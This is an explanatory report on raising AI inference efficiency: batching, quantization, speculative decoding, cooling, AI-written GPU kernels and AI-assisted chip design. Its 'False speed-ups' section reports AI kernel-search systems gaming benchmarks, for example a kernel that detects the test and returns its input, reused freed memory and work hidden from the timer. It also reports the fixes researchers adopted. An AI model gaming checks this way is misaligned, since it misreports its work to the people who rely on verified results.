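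The gains from lower precision and batching partly overlap, because halving *W* has the same effect on *W*/*B* as doubling *B*. In the example, either halving the weights or doubling the batch to 128 users raises output to 9,800 tokens per second. Doing both gives about 12,200, whereas multiplying the two gains would give 13,600. However, the FP8 results show that a larger batch can also make lower precision more useful, by giving the faster arithmetic enough work to save more time than conversion takes.

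The main risk is a loss of quality, and the evidence on this is weaker for smaller formats. NVIDIA claims that its 4-bit format, NVFP4, can match the accuracy of FP8 at higher throughput, but gives no figures. Tumkur and colleagues' result for 4-bit weights depended on how strictly they marked the answers. Nobody has established a general minimum number of bits, and the minimum probably varies with the model and the task.

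The gains from using fewer bits are still limited. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the stored numbers by a factor of 4, but an operator can do that only once. The smallest format that stores a separate value for every weight is 1 bit, so a company that already serves its models in 4 bits could cut weight traffic by at most another factor of 4, and only if the models still worked. The scaling factors stored alongside the numbers would make that gain slightly smaller.

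### KV-cache compression

The KV cache holds keys and values for every token of a user's text, in every layer of the model. Attention, the operation that uses them, runs in several parallel parts called heads. Niu and colleagues give the cache size per token as:

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each. Storing the keys and values in a 16-bit format takes 131,072 bytes per token, so the 0.5 GB in the example would hold about 3,800 tokens.

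Each factor in the formula can be reduced. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, and Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues find that energy per token falls linearly as more heads share a set. Multi-head latent attention stores a compressed version of the keys and values and reconstructs them from it. Developers normally build such designs into a model before training it. Once a model is finished, an operator can store the cache in fewer bits or discard the entries for parts of the earlier text.

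A comparison by Chung and colleagues suggests how much energy a smaller cache could save. They ran Qwen 3 32B on conversation and on hard science questions, where its answers were 11 times as long and its caches correspondingly larger. With 128 users in both cases, the science questions took 1.5 times as much energy per token. With the largest batch that fitted for each task, they took 2.1 times as much, because the long caches left room for only 128 users instead of 512. A compression method that made the long caches behave like the short ones would therefore cut energy per token by a factor of about 1.5, or 2.1 if the operator used the freed memory to serve more users. The second figure already includes the gain from larger batches, so multiplying it by a separate batching gain would count that gain twice.

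Compression can also ruin the answers, as it did with Tumkur and colleagues' uncalibrated 8-bit cache. The potential gain is growing, though, because AI agents work with much longer texts than chatbots. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues cite a rise in median prompt length from about 1,000 tokens or less to 68,000. They estimate that an agent's request takes 13 times as much energy as an ordinary one, or 4.8 times as much when the operator reuses earlier prefill results. Part of any future gain from cache compression will therefore offset heavier requests.

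### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses idle arithmetic capacity to check a small model's draft. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it disagrees with and then adds one token of its own. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, give the expected speed-up as:

speed-up = (1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) / ((1 − *a*)(*kd* + 1))

Here *k* is the number of drafted tokens, *a* is the probability that the large model accepts each one, and *d* is the time for one pass of the draft model as a fraction of one pass of the large model. In their tests on school mathematics with Llama 3 70B, *k* was 3, *a* was 75% and *d* was 12.5%. Each round then yields 2.7 tokens on average and takes as long as 1.4 passes of the large model, for a speed-up of 2. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, *a* was higher, at 81%, but *d* was an estimated 37.5%, so the formula gives a speed-up of only 1.4.

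The gain from speculative decoding depends on checking four tokens in the time it takes to generate one, which is no longer possible in large batches. With 16-bit weights, each token in a pass needs roughly one operation for every byte of weights. If 64 users each have 7 tokens to check, the pass handles 448 tokens and needs about 448 operations per byte, more than the 316 at which an H100's arithmetic becomes the limit. Rejected drafts then take up time that the chip could have spent on other users. *Scaling LLM Speculative Decoding* (2025) describes full use of previously wasted arithmetic capacity as the upper bound for every method of this kind.

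Measurements confirm the decline. *Margins, Not Windows* (2026) reports it for EAGLE-3, a widely used drafting method, on mathematics problems, and *AgentSpec* (2026) reports it for EAGLE-3 in a coding agent. Ma and colleagues measured energy instead of speed. They tested five drafting methods on 11 models and compared each method with ordinary decoding at the same batch size.

| Source | Measure | Gain with one user | Gain in a larger batch |
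|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Speed, Llama 3.1 8B with EAGLE | 1.73 | 1.21 with 128 users |
| *Margins, Not Windows* | Speed, Llama 3.1 8B with EAGLE-3 | 1.93 | 1.14 with 16 users |
| *AgentSpec* | Speed, Qwen3-8B with EAGLE-3 | Over 2.5 | Below 1 above 32 users |
| Ma and colleagues | Tokens per joule, best method for each model | 2.2 (median) | 1.2 to 2.1 with 64 users |

The energy figures look better partly because Ma and colleagues picked the best method for each model and batch size. Their batch tests also used short programming prompts, and every method had fewer drafts accepted in conversation than in code. They note that long texts could reverse the decline, because memory traffic remains the bottleneck even in large batches when caches are large. For a chatbot with short prompts and hundreds of users per chip, a gain near the bottom of the range seems more likely.

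Measurement choices can also inflate the gain from speculation. Serving software normally bundles many small chip instructions into a single launch. With this feature switched off, speculation appeared to save up to 39 percentage points more energy on mixture-of-experts models, because it also avoided launch delays that a production system would not have.

The standard method preserves the large model's output in principle, so its main drawbacks are wasted checking and extra memory use. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, the draft model increased the cache from 144 to 256 kibibytes per token, leaving room for fewer users. *Margins, Not Windows* proposes a looser method that can alter the output. With 16 users, it made decoding 2.66 times as fast on a programming test but only 1.13 times as fast on hard mathematics, where it was slightly slower than EAGLE-3.

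Speculation also shortens each user's wait, which batching cannot do. The largest dense model that Ma and colleagues tested needed more than 25 milliseconds per token at every batch size, and speculation brought it below 25. An operator may therefore use speculation to deliver a promised speed, even where it adds few tokens per joule.

Better drafting still offers repeated gains. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports a method almost 5 times as fast as ordinary decoding and 30% faster than the best earlier speculative systems, with the largest advantage in small batches. Liu and colleagues calculate that switching between existing methods token by token could give a speed-up of 4.9 times if the switch always chose well, but the speed-ups they measured were mostly below 2 times.

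### Separate hardware for prefill and decode

An operator can run prefill and decode on different machines, because prefill needs arithmetic and decode needs bandwidth. This stops a long prompt from holding up other users' answers and lets each phase run on the chips that suit it, but the operator has to move every user's cache between machines.

Running prefill and decode on different kinds of chip could increase throughput. The H200 that Ma and colleagues measured had almost the same arithmetic rate as their H100 but nearly twice the bandwidth. Suppose, in another invented example, that a request needs one second of prefill on either chip, then two seconds of decode on the H100 or one on the H200. If each chip handles whole requests, the pair completes 0.83 requests per second. If the H100 does all the prefill and the H200 all the decode, the pair completes one request per second, a gain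 of 1.2 times.

The gain depends on keeping both chips busy. If answers become twice as long, the H200 needs two seconds for each, and the H100 sits idle half the time. Strict separation then yields 0.5 requests per second, less than the 0.53 the chips would yield if each handled whole requests. An operator must keep adjusting the split as usage changes.

Measured evidence for the separate effect of this method is weak. Oviedo and colleagues give only a combined range for it and other serving improvements. Chung and colleagues' tests show, by accident, that dividing work unevenly among chips can increase energy use. A software limitation forced them to divide the users of one large 8-bit model among chips, so some chips could be processing long prompts while others decoded. The whole batch had to wait for the slowest chip, and the 8-bit version used more energy than the 16-bit one at every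 batch size.

### Scheduling

A scheduler decides which requests share a batch and when. Under the oldest approach, static batching, a group of requests starts together and the chip accepts no new ones until the longest answer is complete. If the requests from the 64 users in the example finish in four equal groups at equal intervals, the average batch is 40. The chip then reads 1.5 GB per token instead of 1.125 GB, and output falls to about 5,300 tokens per second. Starting a new request whenever one finishes keeps the batch at 64 and restores output to 7,100 tokens per second, a gain of 1.33 times.

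*SweetSpot* (Pizzini Cavagna, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes this continuous refilling in NVIDIA's serving software. At every step, the scheduler removes finished requests and adds new ones. This raises output but makes each user's waiting time less predictable. Any batching figure that assumes a full batch already includes this gain, because the scheduler raises output by keeping the batch full.

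Operators who start from basic software can gain much more. *SweetSpot* cites a comparison in which two specialised serving programs used about 5% as much GPU energy as a general-purpose library. The savings came from scheduling, faster kernels and better memory management, and large AI companies achieved most of them years ago.

New serving software can change a model's answers. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that replacing only the attention software changed the text for 39% to 55% of prompts. He also cites a study in which one model's score on a mathematics test varied by 16.6 percentage points across five serving programs. Some of that variation came from correctable default settings, so the changed text is not necessarily worse. But operators should check answer quality as carefully after a software change as after a change of number format.

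The mix of requests matters at least as much as the scheduler. In the *SweetSpot* tests, energy per token differed by a factor of up to 33 between the best and worst combinations of prompt and answer length. An operator can group or shorten some requests, but users largely determine what they ask, so the operator can't count this difference as an efficiency gain. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports that longer answers can lower the energy per token while raising the energy per request, so a company could improve its tokens per watt by making its model wordier.

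### Cooling and power allocation

Improvements to the data center building give a smaller and better-defined gain. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* gives a PUE of 1.25 for Blackwell systems and 1.1 for Vera Rubin. Blackwell systems use air for about a fifth of their cooling, while Vera Rubin systems are cooled entirely by liquid. The water enters at 45°C, which is warm enough for outside air to do most of the cooling in many climates.

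A 100-megawatt site delivers 80 megawatts to its computers at a PUE of 1.25 and 91 megawatts at 1.1, an increase by a factor of 1.14. Eliminating all the overhead would increase the delivered power by a factor of 1.25 at a site that starts with a PUE of 1.25, and by 1.1 at a site that starts at 1.1. An operator can make this gain only once, and at an existing site it may require new pipes and cooling equipment.

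Operators can also run chips below full power. The last bit of a chip's speed takes a disproportionate amount of electricity, so more chips at lower power can produce more tokens from the same supply. NVIDIA says its software lets a 500-megawatt site run up to 30% more GPUs this way. Output rises by less than 30% because each chip runs more slowly. With 30% more chips, output would rise by a factor of 1.17 if each kept 90% of its speed, and would fall if each kept less than 77%. The operator has to buy the additional chips, so this is a gain from the same power rather than from the same chips.

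Speculative decoding reduces the scope for such slowdowns. In ordinary decode, the arithmetic units are mostly idle, so they can run more slowly without delaying users. Speculation uses more of their capacity, and on the model that Ma and colleagues tested, the clock speed could be lowered only slightly before users had to wait longer.

NVIDIA also says that up to 40% of a site's power can be lost before it reaches the computers, so eliminating the loss would allow a gain of up to 1.67 times. The 40% includes both cooling and power that operators hold in reserve, so the 1.67 already includes the gain from a better PUE. If cooling and distribution account for a factor of 1.25, recovering the rest would give at most 1.33 times. That is close to the claimed 30% increase in GPUs, and both gains may come largely from the same reserve. NVIDIA's software recovers some of this reserve by moving unused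 power between racks.

Cutting the chips' energy use can cut a data centre's total energy use by a smaller proportion. Chung and colleagues put the chips' share of a data centre's power at 50% to 70%, and *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) concludes from tests on Blackwell that the chips' own meters are not enough to measure a full system's energy use. If the chips use 60% of the power, halving their energy per token without making them faster reduces the site's energy per token by a factor of only 1.43. A method that also makes the chips faster saves more, because the rest of the equipment then runs for less time per token.

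### Which gains remain

An operator's starting point determines how much it can still gain. The table applies each change separately to the example, assuming that weights and caches use 16-bit numbers and that memory traffic remains the only limit.

| Change | Largest gain in the example | Can the operator repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | 2.25, with unlimited memory and patient users | Only if memory grows or caches shrink |
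| Weights from 16 bits to 4 | 1.7 | At most two more halvings |
| Caches from 16 bits to 4 | 1.5 | At most two more halvings, but new attention designs can shrink caches further |
| Weights and caches from 16 bits to 4 | 4 | At most two more halvings |
| Removing all overhead from a PUE of 1.25 | 1.25 | No |

Better scheduling yields no extra tokens in the example because the batch is already full. The gain from separating prefill and decode depends on the mix of chips and requests, and the gain from speculative decoding depends on how much arithmetic capacity is idle.

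The chip's arithmetic speed limits the total gain. 40 GB holds 20 billion 16-bit weights, and each token needs about two operations per weight, so 7,100 tokens per second requires about 280 trillion operations per second. With 4-bit weights and caches, memory traffic would allow 28,400 tokens per second, but that would require about 1,140 trillion operations per second. A chip with the H100's measured rate of 719 trillion would reach only about 18,000 tokens per second, 2.5 times the starting rate. Neither larger batches nor speculation could raise output beyond that.

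Chips that calculate faster with 4-bit numbers have a higher limit, if the model tolerates 4-bit arithmetic as well as 4-bit storage. A smaller model also raises the limit because it needs fewer operations per token. Faster kernels, including those that AI systems write, can only bring a chip closer to its limit. If a chip runs at 60% of its peak rate, perfect kernels would make it 1.67 times as fast. Kernels have little unnecessary memory traffic left to remove, at least for well-studied dense models. On the GH200, Niu and colleagues measured memory reads within 0.2%, on average, of the minimum implied by the size of the weights and caches.

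## AI systems that write and tune inference software

Faster kernels let a company generate more tokens per joule on chips it already owns. A few specialists have long written these kernels by trying a design, measuring it and trying again. AI systems can now run much of that search. Their published speed-ups range from a few per cent to more than a thousandfold, largely because researchers compare the new kernels with very different baselines, and some of the largest reported gains were false.

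### How the search works

Engineers start with a reference version of the operation, usually written in PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks. They also specify the input sizes and supply a program that scores candidates. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a similar setup for Google's AlphaEvolve system, with expert instructions, initial code and an automatic evaluator.

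A language model then proposes a kernel, from scratch or by changing an earlier one. The system compiles it for the chip, runs it on test inputs and compares the output with the reference output. If the kernel fails to compile or gives wrong answers, the model can use the error message in its next attempt. If the answers match, the system times the kernel, stores it with its speed and picks a stored kernel for the next round. The loop continues until the time or money runs out.

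In *CompoundingKernel*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a large version of this loop that they built at Amazon. More than a thousand agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, worked at once on 235 problems from SOL-ExecBench, Nvidia's public benchmark for kernels on its B200 chip. Each agent typically received one earlier kernel and one change to try. After 10 warm-up runs, the system timed each candidate over 50 runs, clearing the chip's cache before each run.

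The search kept slow kernels as well as fast ones, because a better design may start out slow. On one problem, a complete layer of a language model that used 4-bit numbers, a controlling model took a kernel that ran 9.7 times as fast as the benchmark's baseline and told an agent to rewrite its attention code for the B200's newer matrix hardware. The first attempt ran at only 1.5 times the baseline speed. The next agent found the cause and reached 7.1 times, a third combined the new code with the best kernel so far and reached 14 times, and later agents reached 27 times. On nearly a third of the problems, at least one step toward the final kernel built on a kernel more than 10% slower than the best one then available.

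### Why kernels suit automated search

In VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, the AlphaEvolve researcher Alexander Novikov says his team chooses problems on which a program can check and score every proposal. Kernels suit this approach well because a program can check their output against a reference and score them by running time. The model can be wrong most of the time, because a bad proposal takes a few minutes of computing to test and reject.

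The search is also cheap compared with specialists' time. In *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, a February 2025 study by METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, the agents spent up to about $35 on each problem. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, the savings covered the cost of the search after the improved program had run for an average of 27 hours on one H100 chip. METR notes that human kernel engineers often earn thousands of dollars per kernel, so hiring them pays off only for much larger computing jobs.

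The check has to accept small differences from the reference, because computers round numbers and a faster kernel may add them in a different order. It also covers only some of the possible inputs. A mathematical proof would establish that a kernel is correct, but the best proof tool that Qu and colleagues found covered only about 16% of their problems. One of their early kernels ran 5.7 times as fast as the baseline and passed every official test, then failed on input sizes outside the benchmark because its rounding errors grew. Correcting it reduced the speed-up to 4.2 times, although the search later built on the corrected version and reached 15 times.

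Testing can also slow the search. Early in the Amazon run, agents had reserved every GPU and about five more requests were waiting for each one, yet the GPUs were busy only about 13% of the time. Each reservation also covered compilation, which runs on a CPU. The team moved compilation out of the reservation and made several other changes at once, and the number of kernels tested per hour rose 3.6-fold. In a separate 24-hour comparison on 38 problems, a language model directing the search beat a conventional search program on 35, but it also made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. When the team compared equal numbers of attempts, the language model did better on only 15 problems, so its advantage came from testing more kernels rather than choosing better ones.

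### The baseline decides the size of the gain

KernelBench, the benchmark behind most early claims, has 250 problems that range from single operations to complete neural networks. *KernelBench* (2025) reports that language models tested without a search loop beat ordinary PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks on average.

METR removed 45 flawed problems, added 14 based on newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, and built a search agent called KernelAgent, which made 300 attempts at each problem with most models. When METR took the best result from three models used in the original study, KernelAgent made the code 1.81 times as fast on average, compared with 1.05 times under the original method. The newer o3-mini reached 1.81 by itself, and the best results across all models averaged 2.01. Most of the improvement on the original result therefore came from the search loop and better prompts rather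 than new models.

METR's average speedup could not fall below 1 because METR kept the original code wherever every attempt was slower. The baseline was also weak, since the starting programs were plain PyTorch code that METR describes as typical of small research groups rather than large-scale operators. METR estimates that leading developers spend about five engineer-years optimising inference for each model design. KernelAgent could not adapt FlashAttention 2, an expert-written attention kernel, to new requirements.

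Later models are much stronger. On Anthropic's own test of speeding up a program that trains a model, the speedup achieved by successive Claude models rose from about 3-fold to about 52-fold. A program that could be sped up 52-fold was far from well tuned, so the result is better evidence of the models' progress than of the savings left in a production system. The test also involved training rather than inference.

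Changing one PyTorch setting can turn an AI-written kernel's apparent speed-up into a slowdown. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on the KernelBench problems, taking five independent answers to each problem and keeping the fastest correct one. It compared these with PyTorch, first in its default mode and then with TF32 switched on. TF32 uses the chip's fast matrix units at slightly lower precision, and users can enable it with one line of code. On chains of several operations, switching it on reduced the average speed-up from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 1.67 to 0.88. Over all the problems, the stronger baseline and stricter correctness tests together reduced it from 1.43 to 0.88, so the average kernel was slower than PyTorch.

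These results don't contradict METR's, because the models in *KernelBench-Verified* had no chance to learn from errors or timings, and their average included kernels that an operator would discard. GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 52% of the single operations and 65% of the chains, though on only 32% of the complete networks. But 28% of its correct kernels raised peak memory use. Memory limits how many users a chip can serve at once, so a faster kernel that uses more memory could reduce a service's total output.

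SOL-ExecBench uses a stronger baseline, a version of PyTorch that Nvidia has already optimised. On the 209 problems for which the Amazon team published kernels, the kernels ran at 4.4 times the baseline speed on average, as timed by Nvidia's site rather than by Amazon. Qu and colleagues also compared their kernels with torch.compile, PyTorch's automatic optimiser, and found them 11.2 times as fast. The same kernels were 4.5 times as fast as Nvidia's baseline. Torch.compile's slower speed accounts for a factor of about 2.1 in the gap between these two results, and a faster clock on Amazon's test machines accounts for about 1.2.

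The benchmark also gives each problem a "speed-of-light" time, the shortest time in which a perfect kernel could finish on a B200. Perfect kernels would be about 10 times as fast as the baseline on the two main groups of problems and 38 times as fast on the problems with low-precision numbers. The Amazon kernels were 4.0 and 3.6 times as fast as the baseline on the main groups and 9.2 times as fast on the low-precision one. In theory, kernels could still become about 2.5 to 4 times faster, but these gains will be harder to find. The first 2% of candidates produced 81% of the total improvement in score. Two final kernels were slower than the baseline. Plain matrix multiplications and complete layers, which account for much of the work in a language model, remained furthest from the limit.

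Gains are usually smaller where specialists or other AI systems have already done the tuning. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a speed-up of up to 32.5% for the FlashAttention kernel, from changes to low-level instructions that compilers had already optimised heavily. *CAKE* (2026) reports an average speed-up of 1.27 times for a small matrix-multiplication kernel on the B200. One input size still ran slower than the baseline, and further work on that size raised the average to 1.33. *Aster* (2026) reports a time of 1,114 microseconds for a kernel used in predicting protein structures, a 4% gain over the 1,161 reached by an earlier AI system. The Aster system took 70 rounds of search to reach that time, starting from the best kernel of its own 94 earlier rounds.

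The table lists several results by the code each team compared its kernels against, which is not always the code the search started from.

| Code used for comparison | Source | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch with its automatic optimiser | Qu and colleagues | 11.2 |
| PyTorch that Nvidia had optimised | Qu and colleagues | 4.5 |
| Experts' kernels for a chip still in testing | OpenAI | 1.5 to 1.8, selected parts of one model |
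| FlashAttention, already optimised by a compiler | Google DeepMind | Up to 1.3 |
| Best kernel from an earlier AI system | *Aster* | 1.04 |

The operations and chips differ, so the baseline does not explain all of the variation, but the first two rows cover the same kernels. For a large AI company with mature software, the bottom of the table is a better guide than the top. Qu and colleagues plan to put their kernels into a working inference service, where they expect a smaller gain than on the benchmark because such services already use tuned kernels.

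### False speed-ups

In February 2025, the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced the "AI CUDA Engineer", a system that writes kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch. The newsletter Import AI (2025) recounts that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had cheated the test. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana admitted that a flaw in how the test used memory had let some kernels avoid the correctness check. It apologised and promised to revise its results.

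The company's later study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports a much lower figure. Its search produced an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench problems, which fell to 1.49 times when problems that allowed cheating were excluded. False kernels had inflated the first average, some by appearing to be 50 to 120 times as fast as the original code.

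Researchers have since found several ways in which a kernel can pass a test without doing the work:

- **Reusing the answer.** The test computes the right answer and then frees the memory that held it. A kernel that does nothing may receive the same memory, with the answer still there. METR found one apparent case by inspecting a result that was far too fast.
- **Relying on narrow inputs.** ReLU, a common operation, replaces negative numbers with zero. KernelBench tested it only on positive numbers, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognised the test and returned its input unchanged, for an apparent speed-up of 374 times.
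- **Exploiting a pointless task.** Some benchmark problems have the same answer for every input, which lets a kernel return a constant.
- **Escaping the timer.** A program can place work in a second queue on the chip. Without an instruction to wait for that queue, the timer may stop too early. METR discarded 17 solutions because it could not time such work reliably.
- **Using someone else's kernel.** Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes programs that include a new kernel but never run it, and call an existing library instead.

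The search makes such errors more likely because it keeps whichever kernels score best. If a flaw in the test gives one kernel a huge score, the search will make further attempts based on that kernel. Nvidia, which created SOL-ExecBench, had the same problem with its own agents and rejected 14.5% of their submissions for cheating, according to Qu and colleagues.

Researchers have fixed the tests in several ways. METR removed problems with nearly constant outputs, while Lange and colleagues varied the initial values and input settings and used more than one timing method. *KernelBench-Verified* repeats each problem with inputs three times as large, one hundredth as large and of the opposite sign. A theoretical minimum run time can also help expose false results, since a kernel cannot run faster than the chip allows.

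Older results may still need correction. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reviewed the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each of 59 problems in Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels before using the archive as a comparison. It rejected any kernel that cheated or merely called PyTorch and moved on to the next fastest.

The Amazon team kept its agents from seeing official scores and ran extra tests on the best kernels, but it still had to add rules during the run. Some kernels ran several versions of themselves on first use and kept the fastest, which the team classed as cheating. Banning this slowed the best kernel for one problem by 6%, though the search soon recovered the loss. The team also rejected a kernel that passed every official test but failed on extreme values, and accepted a fall from 1.6 times the baseline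 speed to about half of it. Such strict checks lower benchmark scores, but a production service would need them.

### From one kernel to the whole system

AlphaEvolve is the clearest example of a kernel speedup that produced a much smaller gain across the whole system. Google's chips multiply very large matrices by dividing them into smaller blocks, and the choice of blocks affects how quickly they finish. AlphaEvolve found better rules for dividing the matrices, which made an important kernel in Google's Gemini models 23% faster but cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%. The baseline was strong, since the 23% is an average gain over rules that experts had designed, according to *Google’s AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math*.

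Google's two figures imply that this kernel originally took about 5% of the training time. Running it 1.23 times as fast saves about 19% of its own running time, and that saving equalled 1% of the total. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast version could have cut training time by only about 5%. The kernel may take a different share of inference time, for which Google gives no equivalent figure.

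AlphaEvolve's other large result was a new rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google DeepMind reports that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. In a fleet that draws a gigawatt, that is roughly equivalent to 7 megawatts of new capacity, which is valuable to a company short of power. But if both of AlphaEvolve's gains applied in full to the same training run, they would together raise its output by only 1.7%.

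Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, calls the system a core part of the company's infrastructure. The system had cut unnecessary writes in Google's Spanner database by 20% and helped find better rules for what computers keep in fast memory. Google gave no new figure for its data centres as a whole. The largest gains it listed were at other companies. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and the software company Schrödinger made its models of atomic forces about 4 times as fast in both training and inference. Google doesn't describe the code these companies started with, but it may well have had more room for improvement than Google's own.

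The same caution applies to AI-written kernels for Jalapeño, OpenAI's custom AI chip. OpenAI reports that these kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as its experts' versions, but only for selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks of GPT-OSS. According to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), an internal AI system sped up kernels that already gave correct answers, and OpenAI checked the results on the chip. The table shows how the whole model's speedup would depend on those blocks' share of the running time.

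| Share of running time in the improved blocks | Blocks 1.5 times as fast | Blocks 1.8 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 1.29 |
| 80% | 1.36 | 1.55 |

Jalapeño's software was still new, so part of the AI system's advantage may come from work that the engineers had not yet had time to do. OpenAI partly credits GPT-5.6 Sol for a 20% cut in serving costs, an efficiency gain of about 1.25 times. This figure is a better guide to a mature service because it covers the whole service.

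The best reason to expect a larger gain than AlphaEvolve's 1% is that AI systems can work on many kernels. A specialist normally starts with the few that take the most time and may never reach the rest. If an AI system made every kernel 23% faster, and kernels took up all the running time, the whole job would run 23% faster. Searches that take little compute make this broad approach more practical, but each additional kernel still needs its own tests.

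### Faster code, earlier code and code for new chips

AI systems can write a faster kernel than specialists would have, write an equally fast one sooner, or write a working kernel for a chip that lacked one. Only the first raises the best speed a chip eventually reaches.

*KernelEvolve* (2025), which Meta updated in July 2026, describes a system that does all three in production. Meta uses it mainly for the models that choose advertisements and other content, rather than for chatbots. Its kernels ran 1.2 to 17 times as fast as PyTorch versions, with the largest gain for an operation on MTIA, Meta's own chip. On the language model Llama 3.1 8B, one attention operation ran 4.6 times as fast, but Meta does not report a speed-up for the whole model.

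Meta also reports that the system cut development time from weeks to hours. An expert typically needs two to eight weeks to optimise one kernel for one type of chip. Google similarly reduced weeks of kernel work to days of automated experiments. In its 2026 update, Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve found better caching rules in two days, a task that had previously taken people months.

Getting the same code sooner adds little output for any one kernel. In a hypothetical case, a tuned kernel makes a service 1.5 times as fast, and the operator replaces its chips after 65 weeks. If a specialist takes eight weeks to write the kernel, average output over the chips' life is 1.44 times the starting rate. If an AI system writes an equally good kernel on the first day, the average is 1.5 times, or about 4% more. For a kernel that takes the specialist two weeks, the difference is only 1%.

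The saving matters more when specialists have a long queue of kernels to tune. At eight weeks per kernel, one specialist would need 64 weeks to tune eight, and Meta has more than 8,000 kernels in the Triton programming language alone. Without the AI system, many would remain untuned until the company replaced the chip, so for those kernels the system makes the code faster as well as saving time.

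Each new generation of chips also creates more tuning work. Meta expects a new generation every 12 to 18 months and reports that existing optimisations often stop working when it arrives. An AI system may find a large gain in each generation, but part of that gain only restores what was lost in the change of chip. Multiplying the kernel gains from successive generations would therefore overstate the total improvement.

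The first problem with a new chip is getting working kernels. Meta's advertising models use more than 200 operations to prepare data before the neural network runs. If the accelerator lacks a kernel for one of them, the company may have to prepare the data on separate servers or delay the launch. In one production example, the slowest 1% of requests took at least 61 milliseconds when the user's side of the system prepared the data, and at least 97 milliseconds when separate servers did. A new kernel can remove the extra delay from using separate servers even if it is no faster than one written by a specialist.

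MTIA is Meta's own chip, so little public code shows how to program it. KernelEvolve therefore gives its language models a library of facts about the chip to use during the search. In one test, it produced correct kernels for 160 standard operations on each of three types of hardware. Such a system makes it easier for a company to use chips from several suppliers, though someone still has to write the hardware library and build the tests.

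OpenAI had a similar experience with its Jalapeño chip. A team using OpenAI's coding tool Codex and a model called GPT-Astra brought three models outside the chip's original production plan to high performance within two months. OpenAI describes a team using AI, and its own comparison depends on kernels that human experts had written. It doesn't make the claim in *OpenAI's Jalapeño* (Peddie, 2026) that the work needed no kernel engineers.

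The three extra models appear to be the ones OpenAI used to measure Jalapeño's advantage per watt over rival systems. If so, that advantage already includes the benefit of at least some AI-written kernels, and a forecaster shouldn't multiply it by the 1.5 to 1.8 times gain on selected blocks.

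## AI-assisted chip design

Faster kernels bring a chip closer to its limits on arithmetic and memory bandwidth, but raising those limits takes a different chip. Replacing chips therefore increases output per watt, not the output of existing chips. AI systems now help design some of the replacements. They have made individual circuits smaller and faster and may have shortened the design process. But a finished design still has to be manufactured and installed in a data center, which can take more than a year.

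### From architecture to installation

Engineers start with the architecture, which sets how many processing cores the chip has, how much memory it can reach and how data moves between them. In logic design, they write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies what each circuit does in every clock cycle. Software translates this code into a network of small ready-made circuits called standard cells. Physical layout then fixes the position of every cell and the route of every wire. Throughout, engineers simulate the design and check that signals arrive in time. At tape-out, they send the finished layout to the factory.

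Designers judge a circuit by its power, performance and area (PPA). Area matters because a smaller circuit leaves room on the chip for something else.

| Stage | What AI can improve | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Number of options compared | Predicting which models the chip will run |
| Logic design | Power, speed and area of each circuit | Checking that a rewritten circuit behaves as before |
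| Physical layout | Wire length and wasted area | Long runs of layout software |
| Checking | Number of tests, speed of diagnosis | Simulating a complete chip |
| Manufacture | Little, once the design is fixed | Making the chips and packaging them with memory |
| Installation | Kernels for the new chip | Reliability tests, power connections and cooling |

A fault in a manufactured chip can take months to fix because the factory has to make a new version, whereas a faulty kernel wastes only a few minutes of testing. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), which describes an AI agent for chip design, says that an agent must handle both the logical and the physical steps, because any step it leaves out becomes the bottleneck.

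### AlphaChip and the dispute over layout

Physical layout was the first of these stages in which AI attracted wide attention. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google, 2021) treated the placement of a chip's large memory blocks as a game. A neural network places one block at a time and receives a score at the end based on estimated wire length and crowding. Over many rounds, it learns which placements score well. The paper reported that in under six hours the method produced layouts that matched or beat those of human experts in power, performance and area. Google later named the method AlphaChip and reported using it for several generations of its own AI chips.

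Other chip designers doubted the evidence. Google's main tests used its own confidential designs, so outsiders could not repeat them. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the unpublished parts of the method and ran it on public designs. Simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that tries random changes and mostly keeps those that help, usually did better. Igor Markov of Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, argued in *The False Dawn* that the original paper had withheld the data needed to support its claims.

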